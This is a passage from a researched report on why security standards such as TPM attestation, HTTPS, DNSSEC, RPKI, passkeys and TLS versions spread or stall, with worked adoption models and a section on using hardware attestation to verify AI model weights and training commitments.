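Members of the Trusted Computing Group raised a more commercial objection. A manufacturer might send confidential designs to a supplier on condition that the supplier's computers prevent copying. With an override, the supplier could send a report showing that its computers met this condition and copy the designs anyway. The report would give the manufacturer no assurance beyond the promise it already had from the supplier.

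This objection is correct, but it applies only when the verifier has reason to distrust the owner. A verifier worried about intruders loses almost nothing if the owner has an override. Schoen suggested two compromises for companies that needed to check each other. The chip could let only specified organisations verify its reports, by prior arrangement. Or it could produce signatures that took a lot of computing to verify, so that a company could check a few business partners but not millions of customers. The group's members resisted the override, and the TPM still does not have one.

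The EFF's fears have mostly not come true on PCs, since websites do not generally request a TPM report from visitors. They have partly come true on phones, which use their own security hardware. Google offers app developers a service that checks whether an Android phone runs approved software. Phones with unofficial versions of Android, such as LineageOS, can fail the check, and some banking apps then do not run. The owner may have installed the unofficial version because the manufacturer had stopped supplying security updates.

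### Proving that a chip is genuine without identifying it

The chip's unique key caused a separate argument about privacy. If a TPM signed every report with the same key, a bank, a shop and a newspaper could compare records and discover that the same computer had visited all three. The owner could avoid this by using a different attestation key for each site, but each site would then need assurance that its key came from a genuine chip and not from software imitating one.

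The first version of the system relied on a third party called a privacy certification authority. The owner's computer sent it the new attestation key and the certificate for the built-in key. The authority checked that the chip was genuine and issued a certificate that mentioned only the new key, encrypted so that only that chip could decrypt it. The owner could get as many certificates as she liked, but the authority knew which chip each one belonged to and might reveal it. The authority also had to be available whenever anyone needed a new certificate.

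Version 1.2 of the TPM added direct anonymous attestation. The chip holds a secret number. An organisation called the issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs the number without seeing it. When the chip needs to certify an attestation key, it proves that the issuer has signed its number, but reveals neither the number nor the signature. The verifier learns that the key belongs to one of perhaps millions of genuine chips. Neither the verifier nor the issuer is supposed to be able to tell which one.

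Complete anonymity would help a thief who had extracted f from one chip and copied it into a thousand fake ones, so the chip can also send the verifier a pseudonym, N = zᶠ, where z is a number calculated from the verifier's name. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large number, so nobody can work backwards from N to f. A bank receives the same N each time the chip connects and will notice if one chip seems to be in a thousand places. A shop has a different z and so receives a different N, which it can't match with the bank's. If a stolen f becomes public, any verifier can calculate the pseudonym it would produce and reject any chip that sends that pseudonym.

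Lee-Thorp considered the method quite complex and reported a debate about whether an issuer and a verifier could still identify a chip by working together. Schoen welcomed anonymity but called it a second-best solution for the public. If a bank rejects a customer's browser, hiding which laptop she is using doesn't help her.

### Where people rely on attestation today

The arguments about control and privacy hardly arise for the routers and switches that carry a company's network traffic, because the company owns them and wants to check them itself. Fedorkow and colleagues, who work for the equipment makers Juniper and Cisco and the US National Security Agency, describe how in an RFC. The manufacturer installs the keys in the factory and puts the device's serial number in the certificates, since identifying a router doesn't expose anyone's private life. The manufacturer also signs the reference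 values and can ship them with the router's software. The company's management system then requests a report from the router and compares it with those values.

This avoids many of the difficulties that Lee-Thorp found on PCs, because one manufacturer usually supplies all the software as a single package and the start-up sequence is predictable. The RFC excludes devices that the customer assembles from several manufacturers' parts, and it does not cover virtual machines, which network equipment increasingly uses. It also warns that an insider at the manufacturer could tamper with the software before the company signs the reference values, in which case the altered software would pass every check.

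The IETF's remote attestation working group, RATS, tries to give different systems a common structure. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, separates the verifier, which examines hashes and logs, from the "relying party", the organisation that acts on the result. A hospital deciding whether to send patient records to another computer is a relying party, and it can get a simple answer from a specialist verifier. Other examples in the paper include a power company that accepts commands only from machines in an approved state, and a website operator that wants to know whether a FIDO device checks fingerprints properly.

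Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect every relying party to assess the evidence itself. Their *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, a draft from the same working group, proposes a common format in which manufacturers, distributors or device owners can supply reference values to a verifier. A common format makes the values easier to use, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to produce them.

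Cloud computing has given attestation a use that was little discussed in the early debate. A hospital that rents a server has to worry about the cloud company's staff, who control the machine. Some processors can now encrypt the memory of a rented virtual machine so that the staff can't read it. The processor uses its own key, rather than a TPM's, to sign a report of what it loaded into the protected memory. The hospital checks this report before sending the key that decrypts its data. The messaging app Signal uses similar protection on the servers that help users find which of their contacts have accounts.

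In these cases a customer checks a much larger company. An owner override would defeat the purpose, because the cloud company owns the machine. Cloud companies accept the check because they want business from customers who would otherwise keep their data on their own computers. The protected program can also be fairly small, as Lee-Thorp recommended, so the customer needs fewer reference values.

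### Checking claims about AI

Nvidia has built attestation into its data-centre AI chips since the H100. These chips can sign a report on their firmware and whether their protected mode is on. An AI developer that rents servers can wait for acceptable reports from the processor and the AI chip before sending the key that decrypts its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A user can do the same before sending a model a confidential question.

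Birkholz and colleagues describe a related use on devices that people buy. The manufacturer wants to install a machine-learning model without letting anyone copy it, including "potentially the customer themselves". Its server releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device has proved its state. This makes the model harder to steal, but it is also the kind of arrangement the EFF objected to, because the chip protects the manufacturer's property from the person who paid for the device.

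Researchers have also proposed using attestation to check what AI developers say about their models. Suppose a developer claims that its public model is the one an outside laboratory tested. Its servers could measure the weights file as one more component, and a verifier could compare the hash with the laboratory's. The developer would not have to reveal the weights, because nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. Other proposals would help check promises about training. If a company or a government promised not to train a model above a certain size, its chips could sign records of which programs they had run and for how long.

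The limits of attestation matter for these proposals. A matching hash shows that the servers loaded the tested weights, but it can't make up for a poor test. The report would also have to cover the instructions and filters around the model, because the developer could change them, much as Lee-Thorp's login program could run with different settings. A record of training is useful only if the verifier understands the programs in it. Honest records from one data centre provide no information about another that sends none, so a verifier would need another way to find out where the chips are.

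Keeping the keys secret is an even more basic difficulty. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted attestation keys from current hardware. Anyone with such a key can put a valid signature on a report describing software that never ran. Verifiers can reject a key once they know it has been extracted, but an attacker who hides the extraction may go on using it.

How much this matters depends on who has the machine and what they would gain by cheating. A hospital may reasonably believe that its cloud company guards its buildings and won't take its own servers apart to steal a few records. Attestation still protects the hospital against many attacks by outsiders. A government checking a rival's promise about AI training can't assume the same, because the rival would have the chips in its own buildings, expert engineers and a strong motive to deceive. For such agreements, attestation can currently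 only support other evidence, such as inspections and tamper-evident seals. Better hardware may change this, but the verifier would need good reason to believe that the new keys were harder to extract.

A developer that agrees to such checks also needs something in return, such as a customer's business or the same access to a competitor's records. And someone must keep the list of approved software and weights up to date, which is a lot of work because developers change both often. Router manufacturers do this work because their customers pay for it, but nobody took responsibility for all the software on an ordinary PC. The fourth condition for success is therefore that the party being checked has a reason to accept the check and that someone maintains the reference values.

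## Getting the standard switched on: defaults, free tools and mandates

A firm can have good reason to use a standard once others do, but no reason to go first. Suppose 100 identical firms are each deciding whether to adopt a secure protocol. Adopting costs 10, and an adopter gains 0.2 for every other firm that has also adopted. If n others have adopted, a firm that joins them ends up with

0.2n − 10

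This is negative until n reaches 50, so no firm adopts until 50 others have. If all 100 adopted, each would gain 0.2 × 99 − 10 = 9.8. Every firm would prefer that outcome, but they can't reach it one at a time, because the first to adopt would lose 10 and the second would lose 9.8.

Now suppose that adopting also gains a firm 4 regardless of what other firms do, for example through fewer help desk calls. The threshold then falls to 30. If someone also cuts the cost from 10 to 4, the first firm to adopt breaks even and every later one gains, so there is no longer a threshold.

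A rule requiring every firm to buy the product does much less. Suppose the purchase price makes up 2 of the original cost of 10, and switching the product on and running it makes up the other 8. Once all 100 firms have bought it, each still faces a cost of 8 and will wait until 40 others are using the product before switching it on.

| Situation | Private gain | Cost still to pay | Others needed first |
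|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Private gain | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Private gain and lower cost | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Every firm must buy, but need not use | 0 | 8 | 40 |

A penalty for staying out has the same effect as a private gain from joining. An outsider can also push adoption past the threshold by getting 50 firms to adopt the standard at once, for example by changing the settings of software they all use.

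*A Novel Cyber-Insurance for Internet Security* (2011) credits the economists Katz and Shapiro with finding that such technologies spread slowly until they reach a critical mass and quickly afterwards, unless everyone waits and they never spread. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) compares adopters to hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, and argues that adoption depends on what each adopter gains, not on the total gain. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) summarises a similar model by Ozment and Schechter. Real firms differ in size, and the benefit rarely grows in a straight line, so the numbers here only illustrate the reasoning.

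### The TPM: hundreds of millions of chips, mostly off

In about 2011, Dark Reading reported that manufacturers had shipped well over 300 million computers with a TPM, including nearly all new business machines. Stephen Sprague, chief executive of the TPM consultancy Wave Systems, told it that by industry consensus no more than 1 to 2 per cent of the chips were in use. Nobody could count them, and Sprague had a reason to give a low figure because his company sold help with using the chip. But even if usage was five times his upper estimate, 90 per cent of the chips were idle.

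Sprague blamed ignorance, saying that nine times out of ten, the executives he visited did not know their computers had the chip. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, thought the whole approach was out of date because employees increasingly chose their own devices and software.

A more basic obstacle was that manufacturers shipped the chip switched off, partly to reassure critics who feared that others would use it against the computer's owner. To use it, someone had to open the firmware settings, enable and activate the chip, restart the computer and set an owner password. Even then, few programs used it. Dark Reading considered PricewaterhouseCoopers, which was then switching the chip on for 30,000 of its 150,000 users, one of the encouraging examples.

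Google's Chromebook laptops, which went on sale in 2011, used their TPMs from the first time they were turned on. The chip protected the keys that encrypted users' files and stopped attackers from reinstalling an old, flawed version of the system. Google wrote the operating system and set the hardware requirements, so buyers did not have to do anything or even know the chip was there.

The TPM's first major use on Windows was disk encryption with BitLocker, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007. BitLocker encrypts the disk, and the TPM releases the key only if the measurements of the start-up software match the expected ones. A thief who moves the disk to another computer can't read it. The owner gets this protection even if nobody else has a TPM. But at first BitLocker came only with the more expensive editions of Windows, and somebody had to set it up.

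Microsoft removed these steps over the following years. In 2012, Windows 8 started preparing the chip automatically. A year later, Windows 8.1 began encrypting the disk on some new computers as soon as the owner signed in with a Microsoft account. From July 2016, Microsoft required manufacturers to ship new Windows 10 models with a TPM 2.0 enabled. Windows 11, released in 2021, requires a TPM 2.0, and since 2024 it has encrypted the disk by default on a much wider range of new computers.

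The US Defense Department had tried to promote the chip through its purchasing rules much earlier. In July 2007 it ordered that new computers bought for the department include a TPM where one was available, and it renewed the requirement in 2014. This gave manufacturers a reason to put the chip in the computers they sold to businesses. Yet Sprague's estimate came about four years after the first order. The 2007 order also required encryption of sensitive data on laptops, but it didn't require the encryption to use the TPM, so an office could comply with a program that never used the chip.

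Windows 11's TPM requirement had a more immediate effect. When Microsoft announced it, many owners ran the company's checking tool and learned that their computers did not qualify, even though their processors had a firmware TPM that the manufacturer had left turned off. Motherboard manufacturers soon issued updates that turned it on. The policy also hurt owners of older machines. The research firm Canalys estimated that about 240 million PCs could end up as waste because they could not run Windows 11, though Microsoft's list of approved processors also excluded many computers with a working TPM.

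The TPM functions in common use today mostly benefit the owner without needing anyone else's cooperation. Besides supporting disk encryption, the chip protects the keys behind Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and limits how often a thief can guess the PIN. These keys can also serve as passkeys. According to Biometric Update's *Passwordless authentication progresses but bad password habits hang on* (2026), Microsoft began letting employees store passkeys for company accounts in Windows Hello in March 2026. Some employers check a laptop's start-up report before they let it onto their network.

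Remote attestation to strangers, which worried the EFF most, remains rare on PCs. Online games are the main exception, as the EFF expected. Since 2021 the shooting game Valorant has required players on Windows 11 to have the TPM on. We still have no public count of TPMs in use to compare with Sprague's estimate, but the chip is usually in use on a recent Windows computer, because Microsoft wrote software that uses it and switched that software on.

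### How HTTPS became normal

Unlike most of the protocols Ozment and Schechter had in mind, HTTPS protects a website's visitors whether or not other websites use it. It still spread slowly, because the website paid the cost and most of its visitors noticed no benefit. Bucknall and colleagues report that for years websites used it mainly for financial transactions, because the payment card industry insisted on it. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still did not use it by default, and most smaller ones did not support it at all. Large news sites also could not easily switch until their advertising networks did, because browsers block some unencrypted content on an encrypted page.

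A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS. The owner typically had to buy one, prove control of the domain, install the certificate by hand and repeat all this every year before it expired. Price was only part of the problem, because the company StartCom had offered free basic certificates for years and owners still had to do the other steps themselves.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service started by people from Mozilla, the EFF and the University of Michigan, opened to the public in December 2015. It made certificates free and automated most of the work of getting one. A program on the web server asks for a certificate for example.com, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value for the program to publish at a particular address on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches that address from several places on the internet. If it finds the right value each time, it takes this as proof that the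 program controls the site and issues a certificate valid for 90 days. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

The IETF published this procedure as a standard in 2019, so other certificate issuers could offer it too. Many website owners never ran the program themselves because their hosting companies did. In April 2016, WordPress.com turned on HTTPS for all customers who used their own domain names, more than a million of them. By late 2025, Let's Encrypt was issuing more than ten million certificates on some days.

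Free certificates reduced the cost of encryption, but site owners whose visitors never complained still had little to gain from it until browser companies intervened. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to display "Not secure" beside the address of any unencrypted page that asked for a password or card number. In July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. Browsers also reserved some features for encrypted sites, including access to the visitor's location and a faster version of HTTP. In the model, if a warning costs an unencrypted firm 6 in lost customers and adopting brings a private gain of 4, the firm will pay up to 10 to adopt, even if no other firm has.

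The order of these steps probably mattered. If Chrome had put a warning on every unencrypted page in 2014, people would have seen it on most of the web and learned to ignore it. Small websites could also have complained that Google was punishing them for not buying an expensive certificate. By 2018, free certificates were available and the warning was unusual enough to notice.

In June 2015, before Let's Encrypt opened, the US government ordered federal agencies to make their public websites available only through HTTPS by the end of 2016. A site that had a certificate but still served its pages unencrypted did not comply. Anyone with a browser could check compliance, and the government published each agency's progress. Federal websites are a tiny part of the web, so the order probably did more to set an example than to increase overall HTTPS use.

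In October 2025 Google reported that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS had risen from between 30 and 45 per cent in 2015, depending on the type of device, to between 95 and 99 per cent in about 2020. The share has hardly changed since. Google therefore announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask for the user's permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS.

### Why DNSSEC and RPKI spread more slowly

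DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the domain name system (DNS), is meant to stop an attacker from giving a user's computer a false address for a website. The domain's owner has to sign its DNS records, and the user's resolver, a server that looks up addresses and is usually run by the internet provider, has to check the signatures. Neither the owner nor the resolver's operator gains anything unless the other acts too.

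*ss2DNS* (2024) notes that the root of the directory and most top-level domains, such as .com, have adopted DNSSEC. But fewer than 10 per cent of individual domains are signed so far. The regional internet registry APNIC has found that about a third of users have resolvers that check signatures. If 5 per cent of domains were signed, a third of users had resolvers that checked signatures, and people visited all domains equally often, DNSSEC would protect about 1.7 per cent of lookups.

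A domain owner also gains little from DNSSEC because of HTTPS. An attacker who sends a bank's customer to the wrong address still has no valid certificate for the bank's name, so the customer's browser will refuse the connection. The drawbacks of DNSSEC are easier to notice. If an owner makes a mistake with the signatures, the domain becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks them. In September 2021 the messaging company Slack tried to introduce DNSSEC, ran into trouble and withdrew it in a way that cut some customers off for up to a day. An internet provider that checks signatures also gets complaints about domain owners' mistakes.

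DNSSEC would still be useful, because certificate issuers such as Let's Encrypt rely on the domain name system to check who controls a site. An attacker who deceives an issuer could obtain a genuine certificate for the site. Issuers make this harder by checking from several places, and since March 2026 industry rules have required them to check DNSSEC signatures where they exist. This gives site owners another reason to sign their domains, though most have probably never heard of it.

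Paying people to sign has worked better than explaining the danger to them. *ss2DNS* cites the success of incentive schemes. The Dutch and Swedish national registries, for example, gave discounts to the companies that sell domain names if they signed their customers' domains. Those companies could sign thousands of domains at once, with few of the owners having to decide anything, and more than half of Dutch and Swedish domains are now signed.

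Routing between networks has a similar weakness. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and originally they accepted each other's announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

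Secure BGP, an early proposal that would have required the networks along a route to sign each step, never spread. *On incremental deployability* (2018) explains that the first network to adopt it would have paid for it without becoming any safer, though the benefits would have grown quickly as others joined. This is the model's first case, with no private gain.

Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) required less of its adopters. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement naming the network that may announce it, and other networks can then discard announcements of that block from any other network. The regional registries let most holders create this statement with a web form at no extra charge. Between 2019 and 2021, several very large carriers, including AT&T and NTT, began discarding false announcements. These carriers pass traffic between many smaller networks,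 so each one protected large numbers of users, which made it worthwhile for address holders to fill in the form.

Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI recently reached about 50 per cent coverage, far more than DNSSEC. Many networks still don't check the statements, so this doesn't mean that half the internet is safe from false routes. RPKI also verifies only where a route ends, so an attacker can claim to be one step away from the rightful network. Its designers gave up some of Secure BGP's protection, and in return a network could benefit without waiting for every other network on the route to take part.

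### Counting passkeys

The figures for passkeys are much more encouraging, but most of them come from the FIDO Alliance, which exists to promote them. They also measure different things. A person can create a passkey and never use it, or use it every day on a website that still accepts her password.

The alliance's estimate of the number of passkeys in use has risen quickly. It was 3 billion in October 2025, according to Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*, and Biometric Update reports that Shikiar put it at more than 4 billion early in 2026. Eurasia Review's *The World Is Going Passwordless* (2026) gives estimates of 5 billion for May and 7 billion for October. The alliance combines public data with its own data on deployments (FIDO Alliance, 2026), but it doesn't publish the calculation, so outsiders can't check it. The estimate counts each passkey separately,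 so someone with passkeys for ten websites is counted ten times.

FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports on an online survey of 11,000 adults. The research company Sapio conducted it in April 2026, with 2,000 respondents in the United States and 1,000 in each of nine other countries. Overall, 75 per cent said they had enabled a passkey, split fairly evenly between those who had done so on a few accounts and on most. The share with a passkey was 88 per cent in China and India, 70 per cent in Germany and 64 per cent in France. Of all respondents, including those without a passkey, 49 per cent reported regular use.

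The stated margin of error of 0.9 percentage points covers only random sampling error. The survey was limited to adults who regularly log in to online services, so it can't support Shamas's claim that 49 per cent is "nearly half the world's population". It also included as many people in Singapore as in India. Its results depend on people knowing what a passkey is, and some people who unlock an app with a fingerprint may think they are using a passkey when the app is only filling in a stored password.

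Records of actual sign-ins are better evidence. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) drew on confidential answers from nine of its members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok. Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition covered 15 consumer services, but not all of them answered every question.

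| Average across the participating services | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that could have a passkey | 93% | 90% |
| Accounts that had one | 36% | 38% |
| Sign-ins made with a passkey | 26% of all sign-ins | 36% of successful sign-ins |
| Success rate with a passkey | 93% | 93% |
| Success rate with other methods | 63% | 78% |

The share of sign-ins using passkeys appears to have risen by ten points in a year, while the share of accounts with a passkey rose by only two. People who already had passkeys may have used them more, but the services taking part also changed between the two years. The success rate of other sign-in methods jumped from 63 to 78 per cent, which suggests that the change in services affected the figures considerably.

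The change of wording may also account for some of the rise. Passkey sign-ins fail less often, so they make up a larger share of successful sign-ins than of attempts. If passkeys succeed 93 per cent of the time and other methods 78 per cent, a 36 per cent share of successful sign-ins corresponds to about 32 per cent of attempts. If the 2025 figure counted attempts, the like-for-like rise would be about six points. Use is probably growing, but by less than the difference between the two headline figures.

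Dashlane, which sells a password manager, has measured how often its customers log in with passkeys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026) reports that between July 2025 and June 2026 passkeys accounted for 28 per cent of these customers' logins at Google, 18 per cent at PayPal, 17 per cent at Amazon and 8 per cent at eBay. Dashlane's customers may care more about security than most people, but passkeys also save them less effort, because Dashlane already fills in their passwords.

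The Index also leaves out the many websites that don't offer passkeys, so the 90 per cent of accounts that could have a passkey are all at services that had already decided to support them. For *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) built a program that opens a website's login page in a real browser and looks for 43 signs of passkey support, such as the text of a button or a call to the browser's sign-in interface. They checked the 100,000 most popular sites and found support much more common near the top of the ranking. Many sites relied on another company's sign-in service, such as Google's, instead of accepting passkeys themselves. The program probably missed some sites that offer a passkey only after the user has typed a name.

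Bhardwaj and Sastry also found that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords. Few consumer services have removed the password, although nine of 13 participants in the 2026 Index plan to offer accounts without one within a year. In workplaces, the alliance's survey of 1,400 managers found that 68 per cent of organisations had deployed, were deploying or were trialling passkeys, but employees at 57 per cent still signed in mainly by methods that can be phished. A survey by the alliance and the security company HID, covered in Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows*, found that only 13 per cent of organisations had deployed passkeys at scale.

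A company can keep passwords and still get the main benefit, as long as it stops accepting a password alone. In July 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a fake sign-in page. Eurasia Review reports that the attacker tried the passwords on the real system and failed because Cloudflare also required a FIDO security key. If the keys had been optional, the attacker could have used the weaker method.

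### What Apple, Google and Microsoft could do

Passkeys could have suffered from the same standoff as DNSSEC. A website gains little from supporting passkeys if its visitors' devices can't create them, and visitors gain little from devices that can if no website supports them. Apple, Google and Microsoft solved the device problem by adding passkeys to their operating systems, browsers and password managers. Shrivastava's *Passkeys see uptake, but slow adoption keeps passwords in use for now* puts device readiness at 96 per cent. A website can therefore decide whether to support passkeys by weighing its own costs and benefits. Four participants in the 2026 Index reported saving between about $1 million and hundreds of millions of dollars a year on text messages.

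Google and Microsoft also run some of the largest sites that people sign in to. In late 2023 Google made passkeys the default for personal accounts. Passkey sign-ins to Google then grew by 352 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Passwordless adoption moves from hype to habit*, and Google came to account for roughly half of the passkey activity measured. Since May 2025 Microsoft has set up new personal accounts without a password. Apple's customers could not move their passkeys to another company's password manager until September 2025, which gave them a reason to stay with Apple and may have made some hesitate to adopt passkeys.

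Defaults matter even to people who know about the alternatives. Yubico, which makes security keys, and the sign-in company Okta surveyed 1,890 technology and security professionals, 87 per cent of whom said they were familiar with passkeys. Help Net Security's *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (2026) reports that a username and password was still their most common way of signing in to work accounts, at 43 per cent. About half had received a password when they started the job, and the companies argue that people keep using whatever they get on the first day. Both companies sell the alternative, but their explanation is plausible, because an employee has little reason to ask for a different sign-in method when the current one works.

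A default does not move everyone to the new method, though. Google made passkeys the default nearly three years ago, but *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that they still account for fewer than three in ten of the Google logins Dashlane measured. People with old habits, shared computers or a lost phone go back to the password as long as Google accepts it. To move these users, a service has to remove the old method. LY Corporation has announced that it will require passkeys for Yahoo Japan users starting in spring 2027, but few other large services have set such a date.

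### When a mandate helps

The US government has ordered its agencies to adopt several computing standards, with very different results. One was IPv6, which provides far more addresses than its predecessor, IPv4. IPv6 dates from 1998 but, according to Bucknall and colleagues, still serves only about half of internet users because it doesn't work directly with IPv4.

| Standard and date of order | What agencies had to do | What happened |
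|---|---|---|
| OSI, in force from 1990 | Buy products that could use it | Many bought them and went on using TCP/IP |
| IPv6, 2005 | Show by June 2008 that their main networks could carry it | Agencies passed the test, and many then left IPv6 off |
| TPM, 2007 (Defense Department only) | Buy computers that contained one | Most chips stayed off for years |
| DNSSEC, 2008 | Sign their domains | Many missed the deadline, but most federal domains now have signatures |
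| HTTPS, 2015 | Serve public websites only through it | Most sites had switched within about a year of the deadline |

An agency could obey the orders on OSI, IPv6 and the TPM by having its purchasing department tick a box or an engineer run a test, without changing how anyone worked. The HTTPS order applied to what visitors received, and anyone could check it from outside in a few seconds, whereas the Defense Department could not easily have counted the TPMs in use. The government also learned to require use of IPv6, and in 2020 it set targets for the share of equipment that must run on IPv6 alone.

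A mandate's effect also depends on whether the organizations it covers can produce the benefit by themselves. When a federal agency moves to HTTPS, it protects its visitors at once. Signing its domains protects only the visitors whose internet providers check the signatures, and the order did not apply to those providers.

Requiring people to use a standard is also risky, because the standard may be bad. If the government had forced agencies to run everything on OSI, or to buy only operating systems from the higher classes of the Orange Book, it would have done more harm than it did by paying for features that people could ignore. A regulator should therefore wait until a standard works in practice and is affordable. FIDO had been in use for about a decade before the Philippine central bank told financial institutions to adopt FIDO sign-in by 2026, as Mobile ID World reports. A requirement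 should also leave room for something better, for instance by requiring sign-in that resists phishing instead of naming a product.

Requiring only that a product be present can be useful later. Microsoft could make Windows 11 depend on the TPM because most recent computers already had one. But for many years the chips were an expense with almost no return, and they became useful only when a company that controlled the software made it depend on them. A government that requires presence without knowing who will put the product to use risks it going unused.

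HTTPS, passkeys and the TPM all spread once a handful of companies changed the defaults. No company like Google or Microsoft can do this for DNSSEC, but in some countries the registry can pay domain name sellers to turn it on for all their customers. The fifth condition for success is therefore that a few actors can make the standard the default, or that a buyer or regulator can require that it be used, not just available.

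## Repairing and replacing a standard in use

A flaw in a standard that is the default on a billion devices affects all of them. Nobody can update them all at once, so old and new versions have to coexist for years. Suppose 80 per cent of browsers and 80 per cent of servers support a repaired protocol, while all of them still support the flawed one. If browsers connect to servers at random, only 64 per cent of connections (0.8 × 0.8) can use the repaired version.

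An attacker may be able to weaken those connections as well, by interfering with the opening messages until both sides fall back to the flawed version. Engineers call this a downgrade attack, and the fixed pattern in TLS 1.3's random number guards against it. The surest defence is to disable the old version, but if one browser company does so alone, its users can't reach 20 per cent of servers, and some users will switch to a browser that still can.

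### Retiring the early versions of TLS

The IETF has banned four versions of the web's encryption protocol, including two that Netscape published as SSL.

| Version | Published | Banned by the IETF | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | 2011 | 16 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 2015 | 19 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 2021 | 22 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 2021 | 15 |

*Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) explains that both versions rely on SHA-1 to detect whether anyone has altered the opening messages of a connection. An attacker could defeat this check and force a downgrade with about 2⁷⁷ operations. Cryptographers now usually aim to require at least 2¹²⁸, about two quadrillion times as many. Neither version lets the browser and server choose a stronger hash function for their signatures, so the only remedy was to move to a newer version. TLS 1.2 had been available since 2008,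 13 years before the IETF banned the two older versions.

The ban also amended 84 other RFCs, some of which still recommended TLS 1.0 as the most widely used version. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledge that anyone who obeys the ban will lose contact with systems that support nothing newer. But waiting is risky too, because as programmers drop the old versions from their libraries, anyone who still needs them has to keep an outdated library, and the next flaw in it may never be fixed.

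The IETF can't switch off old versions of a protocol itself. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020, so none of them had to fear losing users to the others. At the time of the announcement, only around 1 per cent of their connections used the old versions. But Mozilla briefly turned them back on in March 2020 because some government websites with information about Covid-19 supported nothing newer.

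An old version of a protocol can endanger people who never use it. In 2016, researchers published an attack called DROWN, which exploited a server's support for SSL 2.0 to decrypt some recorded modern TLS connections that used the same key. Browsers had dropped SSL 2.0 long before, and the IETF had banned it five years earlier, but about a third of HTTPS servers were vulnerable.

### Why TLS 1.3 had to look like TLS 1.2

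TLS was supposed to make new versions easy to introduce. A server that doesn't recognise a version number should reply with the highest version it supports, but some servers closed the connection instead. Browsers used to respond by retrying with an older version, which made it easy for attackers to force a downgrade. In the POODLE attack of 2014, an attacker kept interrupting the connection until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0.

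Network equipment caused more trouble. Many companies and schools have firewalls and filters that inspect the opening messages of each connection, and some blocked any messages that didn't match the TLS versions they supported. When Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, many laptops in a Maryland school district could no longer connect through the district's filter, so Google turned the draft off. The filter's manufacturer was at fault, but users blamed the browser because that was what had changed.

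The working group solved this by making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. A TLS 1.3 browser puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and lists the versions it supports in an extension, which older equipment ignores. The rest of the exchange looks like a browser and server resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 connection. The server sends back the browser's session identifier, which has no other purpose, and both sides can send a message that used to signal a change of keys but now does nothing.

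Browser companies found this problem by trying drafts of TLS 1.3 on real networks. The researchers who analysed the protocol before publication could not have found it with their proofs, which modelled an attacker who blocks messages on purpose but not a badly written filter that blocks them by accident. Chrome's engineers began inserting meaningless values into the opening message at random. A server or filter should ignore them, and if it doesn't, its manufacturer will find out immediately instead of years later, when the IETF needs a new value for something important.

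### From TPM 1.2 to TPM 2.0

TPM 1.2, published in 2003, used a single built-in hash function, SHA-1, throughout. In 2005, cryptographers showed that SHA-1 was weaker than expected. Replacing it with SHA-256, whose hashes are 96 bits longer, would have meant redesigning the chip's data formats. In the Trusted Computing Group's anniversary account, Challener recalls that when he and Grawrock counted the bits they could fit into a single encrypted block, they had about three to spare.

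The group published TPM 2.0 in 2014. Keys and signatures in the new version carry a label identifying their algorithm, so the group can add another algorithm without redesigning everything else. The chip can also keep a separate set of registers for each hash function, so a computer can record the same start-up with both SHA-1 and SHA-256 while verifiers move from one to the other. The designers also made authorisation uniform, and a program can now require, for example, a signature from a fingerprint reader before the chip uses a key.

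Programs written for version 1.2 don't work with version 2.0. Manufacturers offered firmware updates for some chips, but most owners got the new version only when they bought a new computer. The change was less disruptive than it might have been because few people were using the old chips. It also came in time, before researchers broke SHA-1 in practice in 2017.

### Algorithms that resist quantum computers

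A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key algorithms that TLS, FIDO and the TPM have relied on. Nobody is known to have one, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when to act. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the algorithms takes y years and a suitable computer arrives in z years, the data is at risk when

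x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, replacing its encryption takes 10, and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 25. Records sent just before the replacement is complete will be exposed for the last five of their 20 years.

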